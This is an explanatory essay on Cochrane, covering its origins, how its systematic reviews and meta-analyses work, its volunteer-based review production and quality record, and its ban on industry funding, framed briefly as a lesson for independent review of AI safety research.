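# Cochrane as an independent reviewer of medical evidence, and its lessons for AI safety

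## What is Cochrane, and why was it founded?

Cochrane is a British charity and worldwide network that publishes systematic reviews of health care. In a systematic review, researchers find, appraise and summarise all the research on one question, using methods they fixed in advance. Doctors and patients use Cochrane's reviews to choose between treatments, and health authorities use them to write guidelines. The World Health Organization (WHO) drew on dozens of them for its guidance on breastfeeding and malaria and its list of essential medicines. Researchers founded Cochrane in Oxford in 1993 as the Cochrane Collaboration, named after the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. It takes no money from companies with an interest in its findings, and many of its contributors work unpaid.

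Artificial intelligence now raises the same question of who should review evidence and who should pay for it. The companies that build the most capable AI models also produce a good deal of the research on whether those models are safe, much as drug companies run trials of their own drugs. Medicine has used independent review as one way to address this problem for more than thirty years, and Cochrane is the best-known example.

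### How a systematic review works

Cochrane's founders objected to the way experts summarised research for their colleagues. Chalmers, Enkin and Keirse (1993) accused scientists of a double standard because they take great care to describe how they guarded against bias and chance in a new experiment, but often drop that care when they discuss how the result fits with earlier ones. The three cited a 1987 study by Cynthia Mulrow, who examined review articles in four major medical journals and concluded that the reviews did not routinely use scientific methods to find, assess and combine research. This mattered because people who provide care rely more on reviews than on reports of single experiments.

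A systematic review is meant to be as rigorous as the experiments it summarizes. One example is the treatment behind Cochrane's logo, a short course of corticosteroids that can be given to a woman who is about to give birth too early. The drugs reach the baby and help its lungs mature faster. The question is whether this saves babies' lives.

Reviewers begin by making that question precise. They name a population (women likely to give birth prematurely), an intervention (the steroids), a comparison (a placebo, or no steroids) and the outcomes that matter (the baby's death, or serious trouble with breathing). They then write a protocol, which sets out which studies will qualify and how the reviewers will analyse them. Cochrane publishes the protocol before anyone has worked out the results, because a reviewer who already knows what each trial found can, without meaning to, define the question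 in a way that excludes a trial with unwelcome results.

Reviewers next search for every relevant trial, including unpublished ones, because researchers and sponsors are more likely to publish a success than a disappointment. Clarke and Langhorne (2001), in *Revisiting the Cochrane Collaboration*, called finding trials the major hurdle that reviewers faced in 1992. According to *Methodological developments in searching for studies for systematic reviews*, MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, then listed only about 20,000 reports as randomised trials (experiments in which chance decides who receives which treatment), and had offered that label as a publication type only since 1991. Few medical librarians knew what a systematic review required. Cochrane contributors responded by building their own register, which held more than 700,000 records of trials by September 2013, according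 to *Cochrane methods*.

After the search, the authors check each report against the criteria in the protocol and keep the studies that qualify. Normally two people do this separately and compare their decisions. They also assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw in its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. They check whether chance decided who got the steroids or a doctor could steer the healthier women into one group, whether many participants dropped out, and whether the researchers measured five outcomes but reported only the two that looked good. A large trial with a serious flaw can mislead more than a small sound one because its size gives it more weight.

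If the trials are similar enough, the authors pool them statistically, a step called meta-analysis. The Oxford team whose work led to Cochrane did it with odds ratios. Suppose that in one trial $a$ treated babies die and $b$ survive, while $c$ untreated babies die and $d$ survive. The odds ratio is

$$OR = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

and a value below 1 favours the treatment. In one standard way of pooling, the statistician takes the logarithm of each trial's odds ratio and averages them, giving trial $i$ a weight of $w_i = 1/v_i$, where $v_i = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d$ measures how uncertain that trial's result is:

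$$\ln OR_{pooled} = \frac{\sum w_i \ln OR_i}{\sum w_i}$$

Big trials with many deaths therefore count for more, but each treated baby is still compared only with untreated babies from the same trial. Simply adding up all the deaths would also compare babies from different trials.

Pooling trials can make the estimate of a treatment's effect more precise, as an invented example shows. In a trial of 200 babies, 10 of 100 die with the treatment and 15 of 100 die without it. The odds ratio is 0.63, which looks like a large benefit, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 0.27 to 1.48. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a much larger benefit to harm. Pooling five trials with exactly that result leaves the estimate at 0.63 but narrows the interval to between 0.43 and 0.92, which makes chance alone an unlikely explanation.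 A doctor who read the five reports separately could well have concluded each time that nobody had shown the treatment to work.

Reviewers draw this as a forest plot. Each trial is a horizontal line as long as its confidence interval, a vertical line marks "no difference", and a diamond at the bottom shows the pooled estimate. Cochrane's logo is a simplified forest plot of steroid trials, with the diamond on the side that favours the steroids. *From meta‐analysis to Cochrane reviews* traces the logo to one of the Oxford meta-analyses. *Chapter I* of Cochrane's handbook for authors (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) credits a later Cochrane review of the same treatment, among others, with changing practice around the world.

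Finally, the authors rate the certainty of each pooled result using a scheme called GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. The authors lower the rating if the trials have a serious risk of bias, contradict one another, studied people or outcomes that differ from those in the review's question, or included too few participants for a precise estimate. They also lower it if trials with less favourable results seem to have gone unpublished.

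Two cases from Oxford, both older than GRADE, show why a pooled number needs a certainty rating. In 1978 Iain Chalmers, a British doctor turned researcher, combined four randomised comparisons of ways to monitor babies during labour, one of them unpublished. Chalmers (2018) recalls in *Adrian Grant’s pioneering use of evidence synthesis in perinatal medicine, 1980–1992* that the trials covered just over two thousand births, and only thirteen of the babies had seizures. Seizures were less common when staff monitored the baby's heart rate continuously, with blood tests where needed, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But thirteen cases is very little evidence, so his colleague Adrian Grant ran a new trial with more than 10,000 women and babies, which confirmed the result.

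The other case concerned phenobarbitone, a sedative that doctors gave to premature babies to try to prevent bleeding in the brain. Chalmers, Grant and their colleague Diana Elbourne pooled four trials in 1984 and got a relative risk of 0.36, which would mean that treated babies bled about a third as often as the others. They published the figure in *The Lancet* with a warning that it could easily reflect chance, and used it to argue for larger trials that many hospitals would run together.

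Most Cochrane reviews follow this pattern and ask about the effects of a treatment. Reviewers prefer randomised trials but use other kinds of study where trials are unlikely to exist, for instance on rare side effects or on reforms of a whole health system. Cochrane also reviews the accuracy of diagnostic tests, how diseases tend to progress, other reviews, and research methods. According to Cumpston and colleagues, a review often takes more than two years from protocol to completion.

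### From a complaint to a register of trials

Archie Cochrane (1909–1988) directed a Medical Research Council epidemiology unit in Cardiff. In his book *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972) he argued that health services should rest on better evidence, above all randomised trials. In 1979 he turned from the lack of trials to the neglect of existing ones. It was "a great criticism of our profession", he wrote, that doctors had not organised "a critical summary, by specialty or subspecialty, adapted periodically" of all the relevant trials. He was describing most of what the organisation Cochrane would later do, which was to review trials critically, cover whole fields of medicine and keep the reviews current. He also gave obstetrics the "wooden spoon" as the specialty that paid least attention to scientific evidence.

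Chalmers had read the 1972 book and, with its author's encouragement, begun to collect reports of randomised trials of care in pregnancy, childbirth and early infancy. In 1978 the British government set up the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit in Oxford, in response to public concern that the death rate of babies around birth was higher than in some other countries. Chalmers became its first director. The Department of Health and WHO paid the unit to turn his collection into a register.

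Much of that work was dull and done by hand. In 1981 Grant and Chalmers wrote to *The Lancet* to ask its readers for copies of their trials and for news of any unfinished or unpublished ones. They also asked authors and editors to mention research methods in the summaries of papers, and asked the National Library of Medicine in Washington to use "random allocation" more often as an indexing term, so that other people could find trials. The unit published the register as a book in 1985 and electronically in 1986.

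Between 1985 and 1989, Chalmers, Murray Enkin and Marc Keirse used the register to prepare systematic reviews of the trials in pregnancy and childbirth, with 97 contributors they recruited from twelve countries. They published the reviews in 1989 as *Effective Care in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, a two-volume work that cost £225. Its last chapter ended with four lists: forms of care that reduce bad outcomes, forms that look promising, forms whose effects are unknown, and forms that doctors should abandon. Archie Cochrane, who wrote the foreword shortly before his death, called the reviews "a real milestone" and hoped other specialties would copy them.

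Obstetricians were divided over the book, and *Systematic reviews and health policy* (Fox, 2011) describes some of the reactions. One commentator thought it was probably the century's most important book on obstetrics. A senior obstetrician compared its authors to the Baader-Meinhof gang, the West German terrorist group. Fox attributes part of the strong reaction to the book's style, since its editors wrote partly as scientists and partly as polemicists against doctors who relied on authority. But the findings would have caused offence in any style, because the book listed treatments to abandon, and respected people were using them every day.

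A printed book could not meet the demand for up-to-date summaries, so the team also issued its reviews as the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials, which subscribers received on floppy disks every six months. *The origins, evolution, and future of The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* (Starr, Chalmers and colleagues, 2009) describes how the database held the numbers from each trial as well as finished text. The software could therefore redraw a forest plot whenever the team added a study, and readers could see how the pooled estimate changed as each trial was added. Every review had the same layout, so someone who had learned to read one graph could read them all.

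### The Oxford centre and the 1993 meeting

The finished reviews persuaded Michael Peckham, director of the new research and development programme of the National Health Service (NHS), to fund a "Cochrane Centre" for an initial three years. (Fox dates the decision to 1991; Chalmers, Gray and colleagues give February 1992 in *30 Years of the Cochrane Collaboration*.) The Centre's task was to help people in Britain and elsewhere prepare up-to-date reviews of randomised trials across all of health care. It opened in Oxford in October 1992. That month, Chalmers and two American colleagues, Kay Dickersin and Thomas Chalmers, set out the plan in *Getting to grips with Archie Cochrane's agenda*, published in the *British Medical Journal*.

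Peckham thought a health service needed research to spend its money well, and reviews could identify care that was useless or harmful. Fox finds the same interest among officials in other countries, a few of whom also hoped that reviews would slow the growth of health spending. This interest helped the reviewers, but it meant that their first large funder was also the country's main buyer of health care, with its own reasons to prefer some conclusions.

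The NHS money paid for the Centre but not for distributing the database, which Oxford University Press found costly to maintain and dropped in 1992. Another possible publisher, an electronic publishing venture of the media owner Robert Maxwell, had ended after his death in 1991. In April 1993, a small firm called Update Software reissued the reviews as a commercial product and sold more than a thousand copies in the first year. So even before the Collaboration existed, its founders depended on a public grant to run the Centre and on sales to distribute the reviews.

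In October 1993 the Centre invited researchers to a two-day meeting in Oxford, and 77 people from nine countries agreed to found an international collaboration. Dickersin was among the founding members. She opened a centre in the United States the following year and ran it until 2018, according to Cochrane's *Remembering Kay Dickersin*. Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician who later directed the Nordic Cochrane Centre, was also a founding member.

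The founders had no money for a central office to manage reviews of all of medicine, so they designed the organisation to work without one. Authors wrote reviews wherever they worked, using Review Manager, free software that Update Software first released in July 1993. They sent the results to a Review Group, an editorial team for one area of health, which passed its batch of reviews on for publication. Starr and colleagues write that the sentiment of the time was "Let a hundred flowers bloom". The first Review Group took over the pregnancy and childbirth reviews, which numbered 615 by 1994. The groups coordinated lightly. They registered the title of each planned review so that two teams would not answer the same question, and they shared the work of searching journals for trials.

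Cochrane still lists ten founding principles. Three are about people: collaboration, wide participation, and "building on the enthusiasm of individuals". Four are about the reviews, which should minimise bias, be of high quality, stay up to date, and deal with outcomes that matter to people making health decisions. The other three are about how the organisation runs: contributors should not duplicate each other's work, someone should always be responsible for each review, and readers everywhere should have access to the results.

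These principles sometimes conflict. Enthusiasts choose topics that interest them, which may not be the ones patients or health services most need, and they may be less keen on the third update of a review than on the first version. Independence has a surprisingly small place on the list, given Cochrane's reputation. In the wording that Cumpston and colleagues give, avoiding conflicts of interest (financial or other ties that could bias a person's judgement) appears only as one way to minimise bias, alongside scientific rigour and broad participation. The founders treated independence as part of good method, and the principles contain no rule about whose money to accept.

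Cochrane's launch succeeded in 1993, fourteen years after Archie Cochrane's complaint, probably mainly because the Oxford project had shown that people could organise and sustain reviews across an entire field of care. Fox argues that this was the project's unique contribution, which seems right, since reviewers in education and psychology had already worked for decades on methods for combining studies. Peckham could judge the idea by looking at two volumes and a working database. Public money funded the register in 1978 and the Centre in the early 1990s, and the first grant paid for a decade of collecting before there was much to show for it. There was also already a network of contributors to the childbirth reviews, who had learned the methods by using them, and many of them helped to build the new organisation.

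This history comes largely from the people who made it, so it should be read with some caution. Chalmers wrote or co-wrote several of the accounts, and he invited Fox to write his and commented on the drafts. The accounts may well overstate the influence of the example and understate the role of luck, such as the timely arrival of a new NHS research programme with a budget and a sympathetic director. But there is no doubt that the reviews came first, then the grant, then the organisation.

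### The organisation today

Cochrane is now a charity and a company limited by guarantee under English law, with its headquarters in London. In 2023, Cumpston and colleagues counted 11,000 members and 100,000 supporters in more than 130 countries. Members include researchers, health professionals, patients and carers, and many volunteer their time. They elect most of the Governing Board, whose members are the charity's trustees and are legally responsible for it. The other trustees are appointed. A central staff under a chief executive, currently Karla Soares-Weiser, sets strategy and looks after the quality of reviews. It includes a Central Editorial Service that manages the editing of submissions.

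The groups around this centre do much of the work that outsiders associate with Cochrane. Each Review Group supports authors in one area of health, and the newer Thematic Groups cover broader topics. In Methods Groups, specialists in statistics, searching or bias work out how authors should conduct reviews. Geographic Groups represent Cochrane in a country or region, train authors there and promote the use of reviews.

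Cochrane Review Groups carry the charity's name, but they usually sit in universities or hospitals and raise their own funds. The original Oxford centre, later called Cochrane UK, got its funding from the British government through the National Institute for Health Research, not from Cochrane's head office. This arrangement let the network spread quickly in the 1990s, because any team that could find a host and a funder could join. But it also lets a national funder close a large part of Cochrane by declining to renew a grant, whatever the Governing Board in London decides.

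## How do volunteers produce Cochrane reviews, and how good are the results?

For thirty years, people writing a Cochrane review dealt mainly with one Review Group. The group accepted or refused their topic, helped them search, edited their drafts and decided when the review was ready to publish. In 2023, a Central Editorial Service began taking over the editing. But the older arrangement produced nearly all the reviews in the Cochrane Library, the online collection where Cochrane publishes, and most research on the quality of Cochrane's work covers those reviews.

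### One review, from title to update

Suppose a physiotherapist wanted to know whether supervised exercise helps people walk again after a broken hip. *Following 411 Cochrane Protocols to Completion* (Tricco, Brehaut and colleagues, 2008) lists the five steps her question would have gone through under the Review Group model: registering a title, publishing a protocol, doing the review, publishing it and updating it.

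She began by proposing a title to the group that covered injuries to bones and joints. If no one else had taken the title, the group registered it to her, and other Cochrane authors could not review the same question. She also needed colleagues, because two people normally select the trials separately. The typical protocol that Tricco and colleagues examined had three authors.

Her team then wrote the protocol. The group's editors commented on it, usually with help from outside referees, and published it in the Library. A search specialist on the group's staff then typically designed the search with the authors or ran it for them, but the authors did most of the remaining work. They read hundreds or thousands of abstracts, obtained the full reports, copied out the numbers, judged each trial's risk of bias, ran the meta-analysis and wrote the review.

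The editors sent the draft to referees, who might include a clinician, a statistician and a patient. In a survey of editorial teams, 86% of Review Groups reported checking whether the finished review analysed the outcomes named in its protocol. The group's co-ordinating editor, usually a senior doctor or academic, made the final decision. Until the Library appointed an editor-in-chief around 2008, no single person was responsible for the quality of the whole collection, as Tricco and colleagues pointed out. Authors could also publish their review in another journal, but the Library had to publish it first. Cochrane's guidance at the time then expected them to update it every two years.

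Several employers and funders paid for this work. The group's co-ordinator and search specialist drew salaries from grants the group had raised, which in Britain came largely from the National Institute for Health Research. Most editors held university or hospital posts and edited alongside their other duties, and referees were generally unpaid. Funding for authors varied. Of the 372 protocols that Tricco and colleagues analysed, 216 (58%) named a source of funding, nearly always a government body, a non-profit organisation or both. Even that funding did not necessarily cover the authors' time.

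### Volunteers, employees and students

The common description of Cochrane's authors as volunteers is only partly true. According to Cochrane's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, some contributors work entirely voluntarily, while others do their Cochrane work as part of a paid job or a course of study. For example, a retired nurse who sorts search results at the weekend gives up her own time. If a university lecturer's contract includes research, her university pays her for writing a Cochrane review. A doctoral student may be living on a grant, and may need the review for a thesis.

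The trustees do not say how many people fall into each category. In a survey of its community, Cochrane (2025) asked people to pick the one role that best described their involvement. Of the 526 who replied, 218 chose "author" (173 had published a review and 45 had not), 101 were staff of a Cochrane group or centre, and 84 chose "volunteer". The survey does not show the split either, because authors who write in the evenings and authors who write at work would both have chosen "author".

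Published counts of Cochrane's people also conflict, mainly because they cover different groups. Cochrane says it had 10,503 legal members at the end of 2024, down from 10,825 a year earlier. Each has promised to contribute up to £10 if the charity winds up. Cumpston and colleagues reported a similar figure of 11,000, and also counted 100,000 supporters, who have a looser tie to the organisation. Other published figures are 37,000 volunteers and more than 186,000.

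The highest of these figures cannot be a count of people who write reviews. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found 8,477 reviews in the Library over those 22 years. At three to five authors each, that makes about 25,000 to 42,000 authorships, and the number of individuals is lower because many people wrote more than one review. The larger totals probably include anyone who has registered with Cochrane or done a small task for it online. None of these totals gives the number of active authors, which matters most for judging how much reviewing the network can do.

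Cochrane does not pay people to write reviews, but an academic who writes one gets a publication in a well-known journal, which counts towards jobs and promotion. A student can use a review for a degree, and contributors also learn a skill. For their own research project, *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025) recruited 27 volunteers through a Cochrane website called Cochrane Engage. They sent the volunteers training materials, walked them through an example and had a senior reviewer check at least three practice assessments from each. Seven of the volunteers became good enough to check other people's work.

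Volunteers also contribute because they believe in Cochrane's aim, which the founders counted on when they wrote "the enthusiasm of individuals" into their principles. In Cochrane's 2025 survey, 143 of the 526 respondents had been involved for more than fifteen years. Career advantage alone is unlikely to keep someone that long, although the people who answer such a survey are likely to be the most committed.

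Each of these motives affects which reviews appear. Unpaid authors may pick a question because it interests them, as the founding principles encouraged, or because it suits a thesis. The authors also came mostly from a few countries. Tricco and colleagues found that 250 of the 372 corresponding authors were based in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Canada or the United States, including 147 in the United Kingdom. Those authors could choose questions about diseases of poor countries, but they had less reason to think of them.

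Deadlines are also hard to enforce because the authors are unpaid. An editor can send reminders, offer help, or eventually withdraw a protocol and give the topic to someone else, but she can't withhold pay. Delays are especially likely when an author's circumstances change and leave less time for the review, such as when a student graduates or a lecturer moves to a post with more teaching.

In January 2008, Tricco and colleagues looked for the finished reviews from 372 new protocols that Cochrane had published between mid-2000 and early 2001. They found no review for 71 of them (19%) and asked the authors or the group's co-ordinator why. In 37 cases the protocol was still active in the Library but nobody had done the review. In another ten the authors said the review was incomplete and gave no reason. Nine protocols had gone out of date and been withdrawn, seven teams lacked time or interest,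 and four had run into practical trouble such as a lead author changing jobs. Cochrane had rejected only two of the 71, so editors' quality control explains very little of the loss. Only nine of the missing reviews had appeared elsewhere.

A later study, *Following Cochrane review protocols to completion 10 years later* (Runjic, Behmen and colleagues, 2019), repeated the exercise with 576 protocols from 2010. By February 2018, 130 of them (23%) had not led to a review. In a survey, the most common reason authors gave for giving up was a lack of time.

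### How long reviews take and how quickly they age

Cochrane aimed to publish each review within two years of its protocol. Andersen, Gülen and colleagues (2020), in *Half of Cochrane reviews were published more than 2 years after the protocol*, measured the interval for 6,764 of the 8,201 reviews in the database and found a median of two years. About a fifth (19%) appeared within a year, and 11% took more than five. Other researchers have obtained slightly longer times:

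| Study | What it followed | Share that became reviews | Median time from protocol to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricco and colleagues | 372 protocols from 2000–2001 | 80.9% by January 2008 | 2.4 years |
| Runjic and colleagues | 576 protocols from 2010 | 77.4% by February 2018 | 2.8 years |
| Andersen and colleagues | 6,764 finished reviews from 1995–2019 | Finished reviews only | 2.0 years |
| Li and colleagues | 8,137 protocols from 2003–2024 | 71.9% by the end of 2024 | 2.1 years |

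The completion rates in the table are not directly comparable. The lowest, 71.9%, includes protocols from 2023 and 2024 whose teams had barely started. The two studies that allowed every protocol at least seven years are fairer on this point, and both suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of planned reviews never appear, or appear very late. The median times run from the protocol, so they leave out the months a team spent agreeing on a title and writing the plan.

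Reviews may have become slower to produce. The GRADE Working Group (2020), which maintains the scheme for rating the certainty of evidence, commented on Andersen's figures and concluded that turnaround time had only increased in recent years. The first two rows of the table also show a rise, from 2.4 to 2.8 years, although two cohorts are weak evidence of a trend. The most likely cause is more demanding methods.

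Some of the delay comes from thoroughness. Runjic and colleagues examined the methods planned in each protocol and found that the decision to include only published data had the strongest link with a shorter time. Review authors who also look for unpublished trials, as Cochrane wants them to, have to write to researchers and companies and wait for replies. The time also varies by type of review. Li and colleagues found a median of 31 months for reviews of diagnostic tests and 22 months for overviews, which summarise existing reviews.

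Other delays had more to do with the team. In Tricco's cohort, ten reviews had two published protocols, meaning the authors had changed their plan, and these were published at about a third of the rate of the others. Runjic and colleagues found that reviews appeared sooner when new authors had joined. An editor with a stalled review might therefore do better to recruit another author than to send another reminder, although the groups may have added authors to the reviews most likely to succeed.

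Updating went worse than first publication. By 2008, authors had updated only 100 of the 301 published reviews in Tricco's cohort, and only two of those had three updates. Li and colleagues later found that 64.3% of reviews had never been updated, and that when authors did update, the typical gap was nearly five years. *Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years* (Hoffmeyer, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) examined all 7,931 reviews in the database in August 2020. It found that 55% had first appeared before March 2015, and that 88% of these had been inactive for at least five and a half years. Those inactive reviews made up a little under half of the whole database, despite the "most" in the paper's title.

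An old review can still be current. If nobody has run a new trial since 2010, a review from 2011 still covers all the evidence, and updating it would waste a volunteer's time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that Cochrane's authors do not routinely state whether they consider a question settled, so a reader who finds a review from 2011 often cannot tell whether its authors have checked for new trials and found none, or stopped checking. This seems to me a worse fault than the age of the reviews, and an easier one to fix.

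*Does updating improve the methodological and reporting quality of systematic reviews?* compared earlier and updated versions of 53 Cochrane reviews. The assessors found that the updated versions had slightly better reporting and conclusions that followed more closely from the data, but were no better designed or conducted. For example, the updated reviews described their searches more fully, but the searches were no better.

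### How Cochrane's reviews compare with others

Researchers usually compare the quality of reviews using a checklist. One of the most common is AMSTAR, which gives a review up to 11 points for good practices such as fixing the design in advance, having two people select the studies, and searching thoroughly. A later version, AMSTAR-2, has 16 items, seven of them critical, and rates reviews as high, moderate, low or critically low quality.

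Lunny and colleagues applied the AMSTAR-2 checklist to 200 reviews, 68 of them from Cochrane. They rated 38 of the Cochrane reviews as high quality and 14 as moderate. Of the 132 other reviews, they rated one as high and one as moderate. A second checklist, ROBIS, which measures the risk that a review's own methods have biased its findings, gave almost the same results. On ROBIS, 37 Cochrane reviews and one of the others had a low risk of bias.

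Part of that gap comes from protocols, which AMSTAR-2 counts as critical. Every Cochrane review in the sample that included a meta-analysis had a protocol, but only 14% of the comparable reviews from elsewhere did. But 16 of Cochrane's 68 reviews were still of low or critically low quality, and fewer than a third of the 68 explained why they included some kinds of study and left out others. Most of the 200 reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, so journals may since have caught up somewhat.

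Studies of particular fields mostly also find that Cochrane reviews score higher, but by a smaller margin. *Evaluation of AMSTAR to assess the methodological quality of systematic reviews* found average scores of 9.6 out of 11 for 30 Cochrane reviews and 5.5 for 65 others. No Cochrane review scored three or less, while 22% of the others did. For reviews about how to organise health systems, *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* found that the 484 from Cochrane averaged between 9 and 11 on every topic, while all 2,928 reviews together averaged between 4 and 7. In *Comparison of methodological quality rating of systematic reviews on neuropathic pain*, which covered 97 reviews, the median Cochrane review ranked at about the 81st percentile and the median of the others at about the 48th.

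The gap is smaller among reviews that guideline writers rely on, presumably because they discard some of the worst ones. *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines* assessed 90 reviews used in guidelines for low back pain. The 22 from Cochrane met 88% of the AMSTAR-2 items on average, and the other 68 met 76%.

These checklists favour Cochrane to some extent, because they give credit for steps that Cochrane requires. In its handbook, Cochrane tells authors to publish a protocol and assess the risk of bias in each trial, and endorses both AMSTAR-2 and ROBIS. In a sample of 200 reviews, *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* found such an assessment in all 100 from Cochrane and in 80 of the 100 others. A high score shows that authors followed the steps, which is good evidence of care but weaker evidence of good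 judgement. Cochrane also gives authors more room to describe their methods than most journals do, which helps their scores because assessors can only credit what authors report.

*Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* found that Cochrane authors often departed from the handbook's instructions when judging whether trials had assigned patients to treatments by a properly random method. Some of those judgements may have been right, since the authors may have had information that they did not write down, but readers cannot check unrecorded reasoning.

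### Do Cochrane's authors favour treatments less often?

Better methods matter more because review teams reach different conclusions. *Cochrane reviews used more rigorous methods than non-Cochrane reviews*, a survey of reviews in physiotherapy, found that authors outside Cochrane were more likely to conclude that a treatment helped. In 2009 Andrea Tricco, David Moher and three colleagues compared 296 reviews from across medicine and found the same pattern, with those from outside Cochrane about twice as likely to have a positive conclusion.

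The results differed much less than the conclusions. Among reviews with a meta-analysis of the main outcome, 57.7% of Cochrane reviews had favourable results, compared with 64.3% of the others. This suggests that the conclusions differed partly because Cochrane's authors interpreted similar results more cautiously.

The team behind that comparison was not independent of Cochrane. In *Epidemiology and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (2007), Moher, Tetzlaff and three colleagues, including Tricco, declared that they were all Cochrane members. Three of the five also worked on the 2009 paper. Their membership is no reason to dismiss the result, and Tricco and Moher also helped produce both of the unflattering studies of abandoned protocols, but it does make outside comparisons more valuable.

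*Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) compares 40 pairs of meta-analyses on heart and circulatory disease. The team, based mainly at Boston University, matched each Cochrane meta-analysis with one from elsewhere that tested the same treatment against the same outcome and appeared within five years of it. Pairing matters because Cochrane's authors might choose less promising treatments to review, and a plain count of positive conclusions would then make them look stricter than they are.

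On average, the non-Cochrane meta-analyses reported somewhat larger effects, with less precision. The two results differed in an important way in 15 of the 40 pairs. In seven of these, only one result was statistically significant, and in six of those seven it was the non-Cochrane one. In three, the effect sizes differed at least twofold. In the other five, the effects were in opposite directions, such as a benefit in one and a harm in the other, but neither was statistically significant.

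Cochrane and the other teams had often pooled different trials. Only 37.5% of the 344 trials appeared in both reviews in a pair. In 2004, for example, two teams published meta-analyses of whether omega-3 fatty acids reduce deaths. The Cochrane team included 44 trials and found no significant effect, while the other team included six of those 44 and found a significant effect. In a 2011 pair on statins, however, the Cochrane team included eight trials and the other team 23. A later review could include newer trials, but the authors judged that publication order could not explain the mismatch in 15 of the 32 pairs for which they could check this.

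Useem and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Cochrane or outside reviews were more often right. They would put the burden of proof on the outside reviews, because those were less precise and lacked common methods. That seems reasonable, but only as a starting point, because a team can also go wrong by being too strict about which trials it accepts. Where two reviews' effect sizes differed at least twofold, other researchers cited the review with the larger effect 130 times and the one with the smaller effect 32 times.

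The same caution has also led to complaints that too many Cochrane reviews are inconclusive. Some are "empty", meaning that no study qualified for inclusion. Participants in workshops after the 2025 survey recommended that Cochrane rethink such reviews. Often the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, and an inconclusive review can still help someone plan a trial by showing where evidence is missing. But doctors have to treat their patients anyway, and two years is a long time for volunteers to work only to learn that nobody has done the research.

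### Did the Review Groups help or get in the way?

Cochrane had about fifty Review Groups in the 2010s, and critics complained that they worked to different standards. The clearest measurements are of speed. Andersen and colleagues calculated each group's median time from protocol to review, and the medians ranged from 15 to 39 months. These medians don't show whether a group was slow or its topics were harder, with more trials to read or messier outcomes to compare. The GRADE Working Group suggested that researchers compare how the groups worked, to find out what the faster ones did differently.

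Groups also varied in how they kept their records. Tricco and colleagues noticed that some protocols had been withdrawn once they became outdated while others of the same age remained active in the Library, and that 27 of the 372 protocols had two identification numbers. These inconsistencies are minor, but they suggest that each group set its own rules for keeping records.

The more serious charge was that groups guarded their topics. Registering titles prevented duplicate work, which was sensible when volunteers were scarce, but it also gave one team a monopoly on a question within Cochrane. If that team stopped working, the question could go unanswered for years unless the editors took it back, which they often did late or not at all. Of the 130 protocols from 2010 that Runjic and colleagues found unfinished eight years later, 93 were still active. Li and colleagues found that when groups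 or authors withdrew a protocol, they typically did so five years after its publication.

Editors who controlled a topic could also control which opinions about it Cochrane published. The people best qualified to edit reviews of a treatment were often specialists who had used or studied it for much of their careers. Some critics argued that this made it hard to publish a Cochrane review that contradicted a group's own experts. An author who fell out with the editors could not take her review to another Cochrane group, though she could submit it to an ordinary journal.

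Defenders of the groups replied that no central office could have done their job. An editor who has spent twenty years in a small specialty may recognise that two papers describe the same patients, or know of a trial its sponsor never published. She can also tell a review's authors when their chosen outcome matters little to patients. At least one group's record supports this defence. *Reporting and methodologic quality of Cochrane Neonatal review group systematic reviews* found the group's reviews generally good, with minor flaws. The reviews stated their questions clearly and searched widely, but were weaker on checking for unpublished trials and planning how to handle trials with conflicting results.

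Both sides have a point, because their arguments concern different parts of the job. Knowledge of a specialty helps an editor judge a draft, but it doesn't ensure that she chases late authors or releases abandoned titles. An office with no medical knowledge could have enforced a rule that every protocol expires after three years. Cochrane now divides the work in roughly this way. In 2024 it still had 28 Review Groups, whose duties, according to Cochrane, were to support authors and provide expertise to the central editors.

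## Which money and which authors does Cochrane refuse?

Cochrane takes no money from companies with a financial interest in the topics it reviews, and it bars those companies' employees from writing the reviews. People with looser ties to such a company, such as a doctor it once paid to give a talk, can still be authors if they are a small enough minority of the team. Cochrane adopted these rules in stages. During its first ten years it discouraged sponsorship by interested companies but didn't forbid it, so the decision was left largely to each Review Group.

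### From the Barcelona debate to the 2020 policy

In October 2003 Cochrane marked its tenth anniversary with a conference in Barcelona, sponsored mainly by an airline and five drug companies. Delegates spent much of it arguing about whether Cochrane should take drug companies' money at all. Peter Gøtzsche of the Nordic Cochrane Centre told an audience of more than 600 that the money would corrupt the reviews, and called for a ban. Cynthia Mulrow, author of the 1987 study of review articles, suggested safeguards for taking the money. Cochrane would limit how much it accepted from any one source and pay it into a general account, and the people who distributed it would not know who had given it. This would have made it harder for a company to influence a particular review, but Cochrane could still have come to depend on the industry as a whole. The audience strongly supported a ban.

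The question of industry funding had become urgent after a drug company with a stake in a Cochrane review provided funding for it, according to *Cochrane Collaboration's stand versus industry funding* (Lenzer, 2004). *Should drug companies be allowed to sponsor Cochrane reviews?* (Moynihan, 2003) reported that the steering group then running Cochrane had promised members a worldwide consultation. In April 2004 the group announced that Review Groups could take no money from "commercial sources with financial interests in the conclusions of Cochrane reviews". James Neilson, who co-chaired the group, said members overwhelmingly wanted a "clear separation between production of reviews and commercial sponsorship". Some members had opposed the restrictions, and *New Cochrane policy tightens limits on industry funding* (Lenzer, 2004) called the decision the end of a year-long struggle.

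Cochrane now claims in *Why our evidence is trusted* that it has "never accepted commercial funding, sponsorship or partnerships". The company-funded review and the Barcelona sponsors contradict this. At best, the claim holds for the years since the ban.

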